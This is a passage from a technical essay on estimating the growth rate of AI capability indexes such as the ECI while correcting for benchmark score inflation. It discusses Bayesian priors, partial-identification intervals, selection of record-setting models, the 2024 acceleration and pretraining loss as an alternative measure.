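| 4 times as much | 0.028 | 43% |
| 16 times as much | 0.014 | 1% |

The calculation follows a formula from Rambachan and Roth (2022), *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*. They note that a 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time if the bias equals one standard error, and 48% of the time if it equals two.

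Unlike inflation, some systematic errors average out. Jo and Wilson assume that the effect of a question's phrasing averages to zero over all the natural ways to phrase it, so an evaluator who tries enough phrasings can recover the capability. They point out that capability isn't identifiable without this assumption.

### From a level gap to a yearly rate

Most of the evidence on inflation concerns its level at one time, but correcting the growth rate requires its yearly change. One example is the gap of 0.12 units between benchmarks that companies had reported scores on and other benchmarks. To turn this gap into a yearly rate, an analyst has to assume when it built up.

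The next table shows how much each inflation history would add to the slope of a least-squares line. It assumes that the average inflation in an index is 0.12 units at the end of a 2.5-year period and that models are spread evenly over that period.

| History of the 0.12 units | Added to yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Present from the start | 0 |
| Built up evenly | 0.05 |
| Appeared all at once, halfway through | 0.07 |
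| Appeared all at once, with a tenth of the period left | 0.03 |
| Fell evenly from 0.24 | −0.05 |

A sudden rise halfway through has more effect than a gradual one because it separates the early models from the late ones most cleanly. A rise near the end affects too few models to change the line's slope much.

Measuring the gap twice avoids the assumption, but it takes a lot of data. In the GSM8K example, the gap between a benchmark and a replica had a standard error of 0.08 logits. Two such measurements, two years apart, give the yearly change in the gap a standard error of 0.057, as large as the growth rate's standard error. Repeating this on a second benchmark and averaging the results would reduce the standard error of the yearly change to 0.04, if both benchmarks had the same inflation trend.

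### A joint posterior

The most complete method estimates inflation and capability together:

1. Add δ_mb to the index and give it a prior, using whatever the analyst knows about exposure, replica gaps and detector results.
2. Fit the statistical model and save several thousand draws from the posterior. Each draw is a full set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and inflation terms.
3. In every draw, find the AI models with the highest capability at their release, fit a line through them and record its slope.
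4. Report the mean of these slopes and the range that contains the middle 95%.

Computing growth within each draw is important because errors in capability are correlated across models. In a draw where all the 2026 models have high inflation, their capabilities are all lower and the line is flatter. Combining the models' separate intervals as if their errors were independent would let the errors average out and make the interval for growth too narrow.

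The current Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be a good starting point, since its standard fit already produces 4,000 draws. But Epoch AI rescales every draw so that its two anchor models stay 20 points apart, which would hide any difference in inflation between them. The analyst should instead compute growth on the raw scale, where the slopes have a geometric mean of 1.

For the test case, a shortcut gives the answer. Inflation adds an unknown amount to growth, with a normal prior that has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and growth itself has a flat prior. If the scores contain no information about how to split the total, the means subtract and the variances add:

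mean = 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49

standard deviation = √(0.056² + 0.04²) = 0.069

Given the prior and the statistical model, the 95% credible interval for the growth rate runs from 0.36 to 0.62. Under the prior, there is a 7% chance that inflation has been falling. If the prior instead had inflation adding 0.15 a year on average, with the same standard deviation, the same scores would give a growth rate of 0.40, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.53.

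Economists face a closely related problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing how an affected group and an unaffected group changed over time. They assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the policy. If that is false, the measured effect is the true effect plus a drifting bias, just as measured growth in capability is true growth plus the rise in benchmark inflation. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, show that with a flat prior on the effect, the best estimate is the measured effect minus the expected bias. The prior on the bias affects this estimate no matter how precise the data are.

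Kwon and Roth applied this to a study of a tax cut for French restaurants. Restaurants' profits might have diverged from other firms' profits even without the tax cut, so they based their prior on older estimates of how industry profits fluctuate. The credible intervals were wider than the original confidence intervals, but still excluded zero in three of the four periods after the tax cut. A capability index could likewise base its prior on replica gaps from benchmarks outside the index.

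In another example, they estimated the drift from data from before a policy began. This method works best with many earlier periods, and they advise caution when there are only nine. Replica data on AI models cover fewer than nine years, so an analyst would be better off with their alternative, a hierarchical model that also puts priors on the average drift and its spread.

Year-to-year variation in inflation's rise matters less over a long period. If the yearly rises are independent with a standard deviation of 0.08, their average over four years has a standard deviation of 0.04. Uncertainty about the long-run average rise does not shrink in this way.

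### Refitting with inflation drawn from its prior

A simpler method leaves the index as it is and changes the data:

1. Draw an inflation value for every score from the prior.
2. Subtract it from the logit of the score and convert the result back into a score.
3. Resample the data to represent sampling error.
4. Refit the ordinary index and the frontier line, and record the growth rate.
5. Repeat this about a thousand times and report the middle 95% of the growth rates.

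The Rosetta Stone fit takes several seconds at most, so a thousand refits would take an hour or two. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% need a small adjustment first.

It is easy to draw the inflation terms but forget to resample the data, which leaves sampling error out of the interval. In the test case, this mistake would give an interval from 0.41 to 0.57. With both steps, the interval is again 0.36 to 0.62.

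The two methods give the same result here because the scores contain no information about inflation common to all benchmarks, but they can differ when inflation is specific to one benchmark. If a draw assigns a full logit of inflation to a score that lies exactly on the curve, a joint posterior gives that combination little weight, while the refitting method weights it the same as any other draw. The refitting interval therefore shows the growth rates that would result if the prior were right and the scores added no information about inflation, and it is a credible interval only under those conditions.

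Both methods need a prior that represents how errors are shared. If a developer's training practices inflate scores, they will probably do so for several of its models. The analyst should then draw one value for the developer, plus a smaller separate value for each model.

The next table compares four frontier models from one year with four from two years later. Each model's inflation has a standard deviation of 0.2 units, and only the assumption about sharing changes.

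| How inflation varies | Standard deviation of the error in yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Independently for every model | 0.07 |
| Shared within a developer; one company made the early models and another the later ones | 0.14 |
| Shared within a developer; one company made all eight models | 0 |

Independent draws make the interval on the growth rate too narrow if the lead passes from one company to another, and too wide if the same company keeps the lead with constant inflation. Both patterns occur, and a developer's practices can change, so a separate inflation term for each developer and year would be safer than one fixed value per developer. Inflation can also be shared across related benchmarks, so if a company trains heavily on coding tasks, the analyst should draw its inflation on all coding tests together.

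### Limits in place of a prior

An analyst may be willing to say that inflation adds between 0 and 0.10 units a year, but not which values in that range are more likely. True growth is then between 0.45 and 0.55, ignoring sampling error. To be cautious, the analyst can subtract 0.10 from the lower end of the published interval and leave the upper end unchanged, which gives 0.35 to 0.67.

That range is a little wider than it needs to be, because it aims to contain every growth rate that the limits allow. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, instead built an interval to contain the one true value. The truth can be close to only one end of the range, so an error at the other end hardly matters. They extend each end by C standard errors, where C solves

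Φ(C + width/standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a width of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.056, C is 1.65. The interval runs from 0.45 − 0.09 to 0.55 + 0.09, or 0.36 to 0.64. Part of the difference from 0.67 arises because the published interval extends further above 0.55 than below it, while this formula treats both sides alike.

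If the width is zero, C rises to the usual 1.96. If C were always 1.645, then when the limits are very close together, the interval would contain the truth only about 90% of the time and would be narrower than the ordinary interval for an analyst who knew the inflation exactly. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) discusses this problem in more general settings.

Imbens and Manski's interval has become a standard tool, according to *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026). It needs more care when the width of the identified set is estimated. In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2007) found that Imbens and Manski's most general result relies on a hidden assumption about how precisely the data determine that width, and proposed alternatives. This problem doesn't arise in the test case,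 where the analyst chooses the limits, but it would if the limits came from a few noisy replica gaps.

Another approach starts from the middle of the range, subtracting 0.05 to get an estimate of 0.50. Inflation can bias this estimate by at most 0.05 in either direction, so the interval is widened to allow for the worst possible bias. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) uses this kind of construction with a simple limit on how fast the bias can drift. When the width is known, this approach gives the same interval, 0.36 to 0.64.

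Such an interval will contain true growth in at least 95% of repeated samples, for any inflation within the limits. The interval is not evidence that growth is near its middle, and the 95% coverage is not guaranteed if inflation adds more than 0.10.

The limits should therefore come from evidence where possible. Rambachan and Roth derive them from the period before a policy began, when the policy could have had no effect and any difference in trends must be bias. Years with replicas could play that role for AI, since capability cancels out of the gap between a benchmark and its replica. In an invented example, average inflation over an index's benchmarks is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.17 units in three successive years, so the yearly rises are 0.02 and 0.05. Three of their restrictions would limit inflation in later, unmeasured years as follows:

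| Restriction | Possible yearly rise in inflation |
|---|---|
| No change larger than the largest one measured | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| No change more than twice as large | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| The yearly rise can itself change by at most 0.02 a year | 0.03 to 0.07 in the next year, 0.01 to 0.09 in the year after |
| Inflation never falls | 0 or more |

Combining the second and fourth rows gives the limits of 0 and 0.10 in the test case. The third row allows a wider range each year, which makes sense because a smooth trend is less informative about the distant future. With real data, the measured gaps would also contain sampling error. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that Rambachan and Roth's intervals tend to become wider when the earlier differences are less certain. A small, noisy set of replicas would then give a wide interval instead of a misleadingly narrow one.

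More scores make all of these intervals narrower, but only up to a point:

| Standard error | No correction | Prior (mean 0.06, SD 0.04) | Limits (0 to 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 0.44 to 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.028 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0 (unlimited data) | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

With unlimited data, the uncorrected interval shrinks to a single point that is probably wrong. The other intervals keep the width due to uncertainty about inflation. The prior then gives a wider interval than the limits do, because it allows some probability that inflation adds less than 0 or more than 0.10.

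### How much inflation would overturn a conclusion

For readers who may not accept anyone's prior or limits, an analyst can report the smallest rise in inflation that would undermine a conclusion. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026) does this with Rambachan and Roth's method. It reports intervals that allow biases of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the largest bias seen before treatment, so readers can check at which multiple an interval first includes zero.

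The table below applies this idea to the growth rate, using Imbens and Manski's interval and assuming that inflation doesn't fall. A conclusion is overturned when the 95% interval includes growth rates that contradict it. The third column compares the result with the largest yearly rise in the replica example, 0.05. The last column assumes that 60% of the weight is on benchmarks with rising inflation.

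| Conclusion about yearly growth | Inflation must add at least | Multiple of the largest measured rise | Yearly rise on the affected benchmarks, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.46 | 9.2 | 0.76 |
| At least 0.30 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.26 |
| At least 0.40 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| At least 0.50 | None needed; the data don't support this even without inflation | – | – |

The claim that frontier models have improved at all is very safe, because it would fail only if inflation raised the score of a model that scores 50% by about 18 percentage points every year on most of the index. The claim that growth is at least 0.40 is fragile, because it would fail if inflation rose only slightly faster than it already has in the example. Readers have to judge how plausible each of these thresholds is, since they are not probabilities.

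Inflation could explain an apparent acceleration only if inflation itself sped up. Ho and colleagues searched for a break in the trend and found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. To explain that whole increase, inflation would have to add 0.34 units a year more after the break than before. If the affected benchmarks carry 60% of the weight, their scores would need an extra 0.56 logits of inflation a year, or 14 percentage points for a model at 50%.

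Inflation is only one reason to doubt the acceleration. The estimated increase was 1.95-fold, just below the researchers' detection threshold of 2. In simulations with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### What resampling benchmarks can detect

Ho and colleagues also checked whether their estimate of the growth rate depends on which benchmarks they used. They dropped some benchmarks at random, refitted the index and repeated this 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two unusual benchmarks.

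This range measures something different from the original confidence interval, though the two look much alike. A bootstrap redraws a dataset of the original size, with some benchmarks appearing more than once. Dropping benchmarks produces smaller, overlapping datasets, and the spread of the results depends on the share dropped, which the researchers don't state. For a simple average, dropping half of the benchmarks gives a spread equal to the standard error, while dropping a fifth gives half that.

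The check can reveal uneven inflation but not shared inflation. Consider an index of ten benchmarks with equal weights, and refits that drop five at a time:

| | Average addition to growth | Range over the refits |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation rises by 0.15 a year on four benchmarks | 0.06 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Inflation rises by 0.06 a year on all ten | 0.06 | 0.06 in every refit |

In the first row, some refits include all four inflated benchmarks and others include none. The interval widens, which is a useful warning, but its center is still 0.06 too high. In the second row, the interval doesn't widen. An analyst would need to combine resampling with a prior or limits on shared inflation.

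The choice of period can matter more than the choice of benchmarks. The main analysis uses data from 2023 or later. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores, estimated growth fell by 0.13 to 0.42 units a year, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. The drop is twice the inflation correction in the test case. They consider the older data less reliable, and growth may really have been slower then. An interval from a single period doesn't account for either possibility, so corrected growth is worth reporting for both periods.

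### How record-setting models select for inflation

An AI model can join the frontier because it is very capable, because its scores are inflated, or for both reasons. Frontier models will therefore have more inflated scores, on average, than other models.

This selection can determine which model ranks first when the top models have similar estimated capabilities. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' analysis were within about 0.2 capability units of each other. If every slope were 1, the tenth-best model could move into first place with inflation of a little over 0.2 logits on all its benchmarks.

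The size of the effect follows from a simple derivation, though this is not a published estimate. Suppose K models compete for the top position. Their true capabilities have a standard deviation of s_θ and their inflation has a standard deviation of s_δ, with both following independent bell curves. The winner's inflation exceeds the average by

m_K · s_δ² / √(s_θ² + s_δ²)

on average, where m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five models and 1.87 for twenty. The next table uses s_θ = 0.2 and shows what happens if conditions change from the first row to one of the others in two years.

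| Contenders | Spread of inflation, s_δ | Winner's extra inflation | Added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | – |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

If neither the number of contenders nor the spread changes, the extra inflation is constant and doesn't affect the growth rate. More contenders raise the growth rate slightly. A wider spread raises it more, by 0.06 units a year in the third row, even though average inflation over all models stays the same. The spread could widen in this way if some developers started to filter test questions carefully while others trained on them more heavily.

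The formula treats each year independently, but a real frontier depends on earlier scores. A model joins the frontier only if it beats the current record, so one inflated score can keep slightly better models with uninflated scores off the frontier for months.

Selection also occurs within single models, because Ho and colleagues use the highest score when a model has several on a benchmark from different test setups. If setups cause random variation of 2 percentage points, the best of four scores will be about 2 points above the average. If newer models have results from more setups than older ones, this selection also adds to measured growth.

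Reselecting the record-setters by corrected capability in every draw or refit removes part of the problem. A model that leads only because of inflation will drop out of the frontier in many draws. But random error remains, and the model with the highest value in each draw will tend to have a positive error. The flat prior on capability in the ECI doesn't correct for this. A prior that pulls each model toward others released around the same time would reduce the error, but its assumed trend could influence the estimated growth rate.

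Analysts can also avoid selecting models by their scores. They could fit the trend to each major developer's flagship model, using a list of developers fixed in advance, or to all models above a certain training cost. This would measure a slightly different growth rate, because flagships are not always the best models available. If the frontier rate is much higher than the flagship rate, selection may be the reason, but the leading company may also have improved faster than the others.

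## Checking corrected growth rates against independent evidence

A corrected growth rate depends on assumptions about inflation that analysts often can't confirm from the scores. They can still look for mistakes by running the correction on artificial scores, where they know the right answer, and by comparing its results with evidence from outside the index.

### Recovering inflation from artificial scores

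To test a correction, an analyst chooses true values for growth and inflation, then generates scores from them with the same amount of noise and the same missing results as the real data. The analyst fits the corrected index, records the 95% interval for the growth rate, and repeats this a few hundred times with new random noise. If the method works, about 95% of the intervals contain the true growth rate. With 200 repetitions, chance rarely moves that share by more than three percentage points, so a result of 88% would show that something is wrong.

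The result depends on how the analyst chooses the true inflation. If every repetition draws it from the statistical model's prior, about 95% of the intervals will contain the truth even when the scores provide no information about inflation. This catches programming errors but doesn't test the prior. Testing it requires fixing inflation at particular values, including some that are unlikely under the prior.

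In the test case from the previous section, the prior had inflation adding 0.06 units a year to measured growth, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The growth rate had a standard error of 0.056.

| What inflation really adds each year | How often the 95% interval contains true growth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.06 | 98% |
| 0.15 | 79% |
| 0.20 | 46% |

The simulated scores should also violate the statistical model's other assumptions. For example, if every simulated AI model memorizes a tenth of the questions and the analyst fits an inflation term that is constant in logits, a true gain of 2.2 logits can look like 1.65, as in the earlier leak example. Adding questions would narrow the interval around the wrong value without correcting the error.

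### Predicting scores on new benchmarks

Scores on a benchmark published after the fit can help test the split between growth and inflation, which new scores on old benchmarks can't test. AI models that finished training before the benchmark's publication can't have seen its questions, so the gaps between their scores should reflect capability alone.

The earlier example had two accounts: growth of 0.55 units a year with no inflation, or growth of 0.40 with inflation rising by 0.15 a year. If a model scores 30% on a new benchmark with a slope of 1, the first account predicts 56% for a model released two years later, and the second predicts 49%. These predictions are about three standard errors apart if the benchmark has 1,000 questions, but only 1.4 apart if it has 200.

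The analyst doesn't know the new benchmark's slope in advance, though, and with a slope of 0.73 the first account would also predict 49%. The analyst can estimate the slope by comparing models from the same year, since they have had similar exposure to the old benchmarks and much of their inflation cancels. The analyst can then use that slope to compare models from different years.

Such a test requires old models that people can still run, and enough of them to average out their individual strengths. It also mostly detects contamination. If developers have trained their models on other material in the new benchmark's format, scores on it will still include the effect of that targeted training.

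### Whether the data taught anything about inflation

A fitted model produces a posterior for inflation even when the data contain no information about it. Comparing the posterior with the prior shows whether this has happened. In the test case, both have a standard deviation of 0.04. Raising the prior mean by 0.09 lowered the growth estimate by the full 0.09, so the scores did not reduce the effect of changing the prior.

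If the analyst adds replica measurements that estimate the yearly rise in inflation across the index with a standard error of 0.04, the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.028. The same change of prior now lowers the growth estimate by only 0.045, because half the weight comes from the data.

A posterior can also narrow because of an assumption rather than evidence. If the analyst leaves out the replicas but gives the growth rate a tight prior, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation for inflation falls from 0.040 to 0.033. The scores still can't separate growth from inflation. Inflation is what remains of the total after growth, so assuming a narrow range for growth also narrows the range for inflation. Refitting with a wider prior on growth would reveal this, because the posterior for inflation would widen again.

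### The speed-up of 2024

The reported acceleration of AI progress in 2024 is a good test case because researchers have measured it in several ways. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but this is weak evidence by itself because their detector has a false alarm rate of 38%. If we assume that the detector also catches 80% of real accelerations, an alarm would raise the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only 68%. The measured rise in the growth rate fell just short of triggering an alarm. Epoch AI also notes that the method looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

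Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The ECI result isn't independent of Ho and colleagues' result, but the time horizons come from a separate set of tasks.

The most careful comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes, one built from several math benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the results of models released in the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

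On three of the four measures, the straight line predicted clearly worse than the best alternative, which used separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the researchers don't claim a precise growth rate. They got similar results when they replaced record-setting models with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This makes the selection problem less worrying, since nobody picks those releases for their scores.

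WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's conditions, five attempts with no outside tools, may differ too much from what companies have trained for recently. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed an acceleration.

These predictions test the shape of the trend but can't rule out inflation that has been rising faster since 2024. The three accelerating measures also concentrate on programming and math, where targeted training is easiest because developers can check answers automatically and train on many similar problems.

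### How much inflation the speed-up would need

To explain the whole change, inflation would have to add an extra 0.34 units a year, or 0.45 units by the release of GPT-5, 16 months after the break. If every slope is 1, the leading models would need 0.45 logits of extra inflation on the average benchmark. If inflation affected only benchmarks with 60% of the weight, they would need 0.75 logits on those benchmarks.

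Few measurements come close to that. In models that happened to be contaminated, the largest excesses ConStat found on newly written questions were about a third of a logit, each on a single benchmark. If the 0.12-unit gap from the Rosetta Stone gaming test had built up entirely during those 16 months, it would account for 0.09 units a year. Growth after the break would then be 0.60 units a year instead of 0.69, and the speed-up would be 1.7-fold instead of almost twofold.

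If targeted training counts as inflation, it probably explains more of the acceleration than leaks do, but no one has measured how much. Before all models received the same task-specific training, newer models led by 19 percentage points on GSM8K, which is nearly 0.8 logits around a score of 50%. Their lead on MMLU was only about 0.3 logits. The comparison also split models at November 2023, five months before the break, and covered base models, whereas the acceleration appeared with reasoning models.

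### Whether several metrics share one artefact

Separate metrics that speed up at the same time don't necessarily confirm one another, because their tests may have changed in similar ways. The essay that described benchmark data as only ordinal argues that this happened in 2024, when the tests behind both the ECI and time horizons changed along with the models.

Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onward test math, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. They also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope, so steeper benchmarks alone shouldn't bend its trend. But it measures capability with a single number, and new benchmarks can change what that number represents.

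Suppose AI models have two abilities, factual knowledge that grows by 0.3 units a year and reasoning that grows by 1.0. If reasoning has 10% of the weight in a capability index, measured growth is 0.37 units a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to 50%, measured growth rises to 0.65, although neither ability has sped up. Correcting for contamination wouldn't remove this apparent acceleration, because the gains in reasoning are real.

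METR's original task suite also combines two kinds of task. The easiest are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the others are longer projects. Small improvements on each step compound over a long task. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up once models have mastered the short tasks and start to improve on the long ones. Scores on the suite do start to rise faster at about 25%, close to the score a model would get from the short tasks alone.

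The argument is also consistent with the exception, WeirdML, which shows no acceleration. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, so the measurement scale did not change partway through. But Epoch AI's explanations fit this result equally well, and the essay describes its own case as far from conclusive.

Fithian's finding that time horizons grow most easily between 2 and 30 minutes suggests a second distortion. If frontier models crossed that range before the break, early growth looked too fast and the real acceleration was larger than 40%. If they crossed it afterward, the real acceleration was smaller than 40%.

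Growth rates for individual companies are also evidence that changes in the tests alone don't explain the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, separates the ECI frontier by company. OpenAI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. The overall frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI took the lead. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's growth may have sped up later because the company shifted to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

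If the new benchmarks alone had caused the apparent change in growth, both companies' trends should have changed at the same time. The new benchmarks could still have exaggerated OpenAI's gains, because they measure the reasoning that its models learned first. In that case, the change in the models was real, but its size is uncertain. An analyst could estimate the exaggeration by refitting the index with the same benchmarks before and after the change, though few benchmarks are both hard enough for the later models and easy enough for the earlier ones.

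### Pretraining loss

A metric that uses no test questions would avoid most of these problems. The main candidate is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. To compute it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each word piece in a sample, based on the text before it, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. If the text is new to the model, memorized benchmark answers and practice with multiple choice have little effect on the loss.

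In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki argued for comparing developers by this measure and published figures for OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and later models have gone below 0.8.

The timing doesn't match the ECI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models and found no break in 2024. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Apart from the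 larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models.

The 2026 break is also disputed. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, partly because recent models train more on code. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the drop in loss but attributes it to two years of delayed pretraining work arriving at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the new rate may not last.

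Anthropic replied on December 4 with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives the company's loss curve alongside its trend on a capability index. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, but each measures it with its own code, so readers can compare the slopes but not the levels. Anthropic's two measures agree in some periods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than earlier models and also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

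In other periods they separate completely. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index (AECI) were 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives approximate figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

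Anthropic names three drawbacks of using loss. First, loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Second, developers can change the loss by setting up the training or formatting the evaluation differently. Third, if companies agreed on limits based partly on loss, as Pachocki proposes, the limits would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could make a capable model look weak, for example by building one that never uses the letter Z. Under such a limit, developers would want their models to look worse at prediction than they are, whereas they usually want them to look better on benchmarks.

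The gains behind the 2024 speed-up came from the stage of training that loss doesn't measure, which is also where developers do much of their targeted training. A flat loss curve therefore can't show whether those gains were capability or inflation.

In 2026 the pattern reversed, and OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, MCI, did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that this happened because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, a skill that scores on hard benchmarks depend on but loss doesn't capture.

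Loss can still help set an upper limit on inflation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their ECI scores from release date and log-perplexity on text from after every model's training cutoff. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate of the open-weight frontier. The result was similar for code, web text and other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's sample contained only code.

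Those 6.9 points combine real gains from later training with any rise in inflation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, they equal about 0.29 units a year, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.38. To explain the whole speed-up of 2024, inflation would have to add at least 0.34 units a year, which is more than the best estimate of 0.29 for real gains and inflation combined. Even if the combined figure were 0.38, inflation would have to account for nearly all the apparent gains from two years of reinforcement learning.

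The limit isn't strict. If models with lower perplexity have also memorized more test questions, the regression attributes some of their inflation to perplexity. Open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 may also differ from the frontier models of 2024. But the calculation supports the same conclusion as the replica gaps and has different weaknesses.

### Judging how models solve easy problems

Another approach uses the same benchmarks but examines how models solve the problems instead of how they score. Once every leading model solves a set of problems, the scores can't show which model is best, but some models may still solve them more skillfully. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether transcripts of correct solutions reveal capability.

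The researchers simulated the problem with past data in science, math, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they selected the questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. A language model then compared pairs of correct transcripts on those easy questions, and the researchers used its comparisons to predict each new model's capability on the harder ones. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one. Neither scoring transcripts one at a time nor measuring features such as length did significantly better than that assumption.

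Much of the useful information is in the reasoning traces. When the researchers removed them, the error more than tripled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many companies don't release full traces, which limits the method for the models that matter most to a frontier trend.

The method is attractive as a check on inflation because it gives a model no credit merely for a correct answer, so memorizing the answers to easy questions shouldn't help much unless it also makes the solutions look better. But the researchers calibrated and tested their predictions against scores on the harder questions, so any inflation in those scores may carry over into the predictions. Calibrating against fresh replicas would avoid this, though nobody seems to have tried it.

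The method is also unreliable when a new kind of model appears. In math and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten periods. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, some of which were among the models that made the ECI accelerate. The researchers attribute this gap to the judges, which had not encountered such models. An analyst who suspected inflation could instead conclude that the new models' scores were too high. Testing those models on fresh questions of the same difficulty would show which explanation is right.
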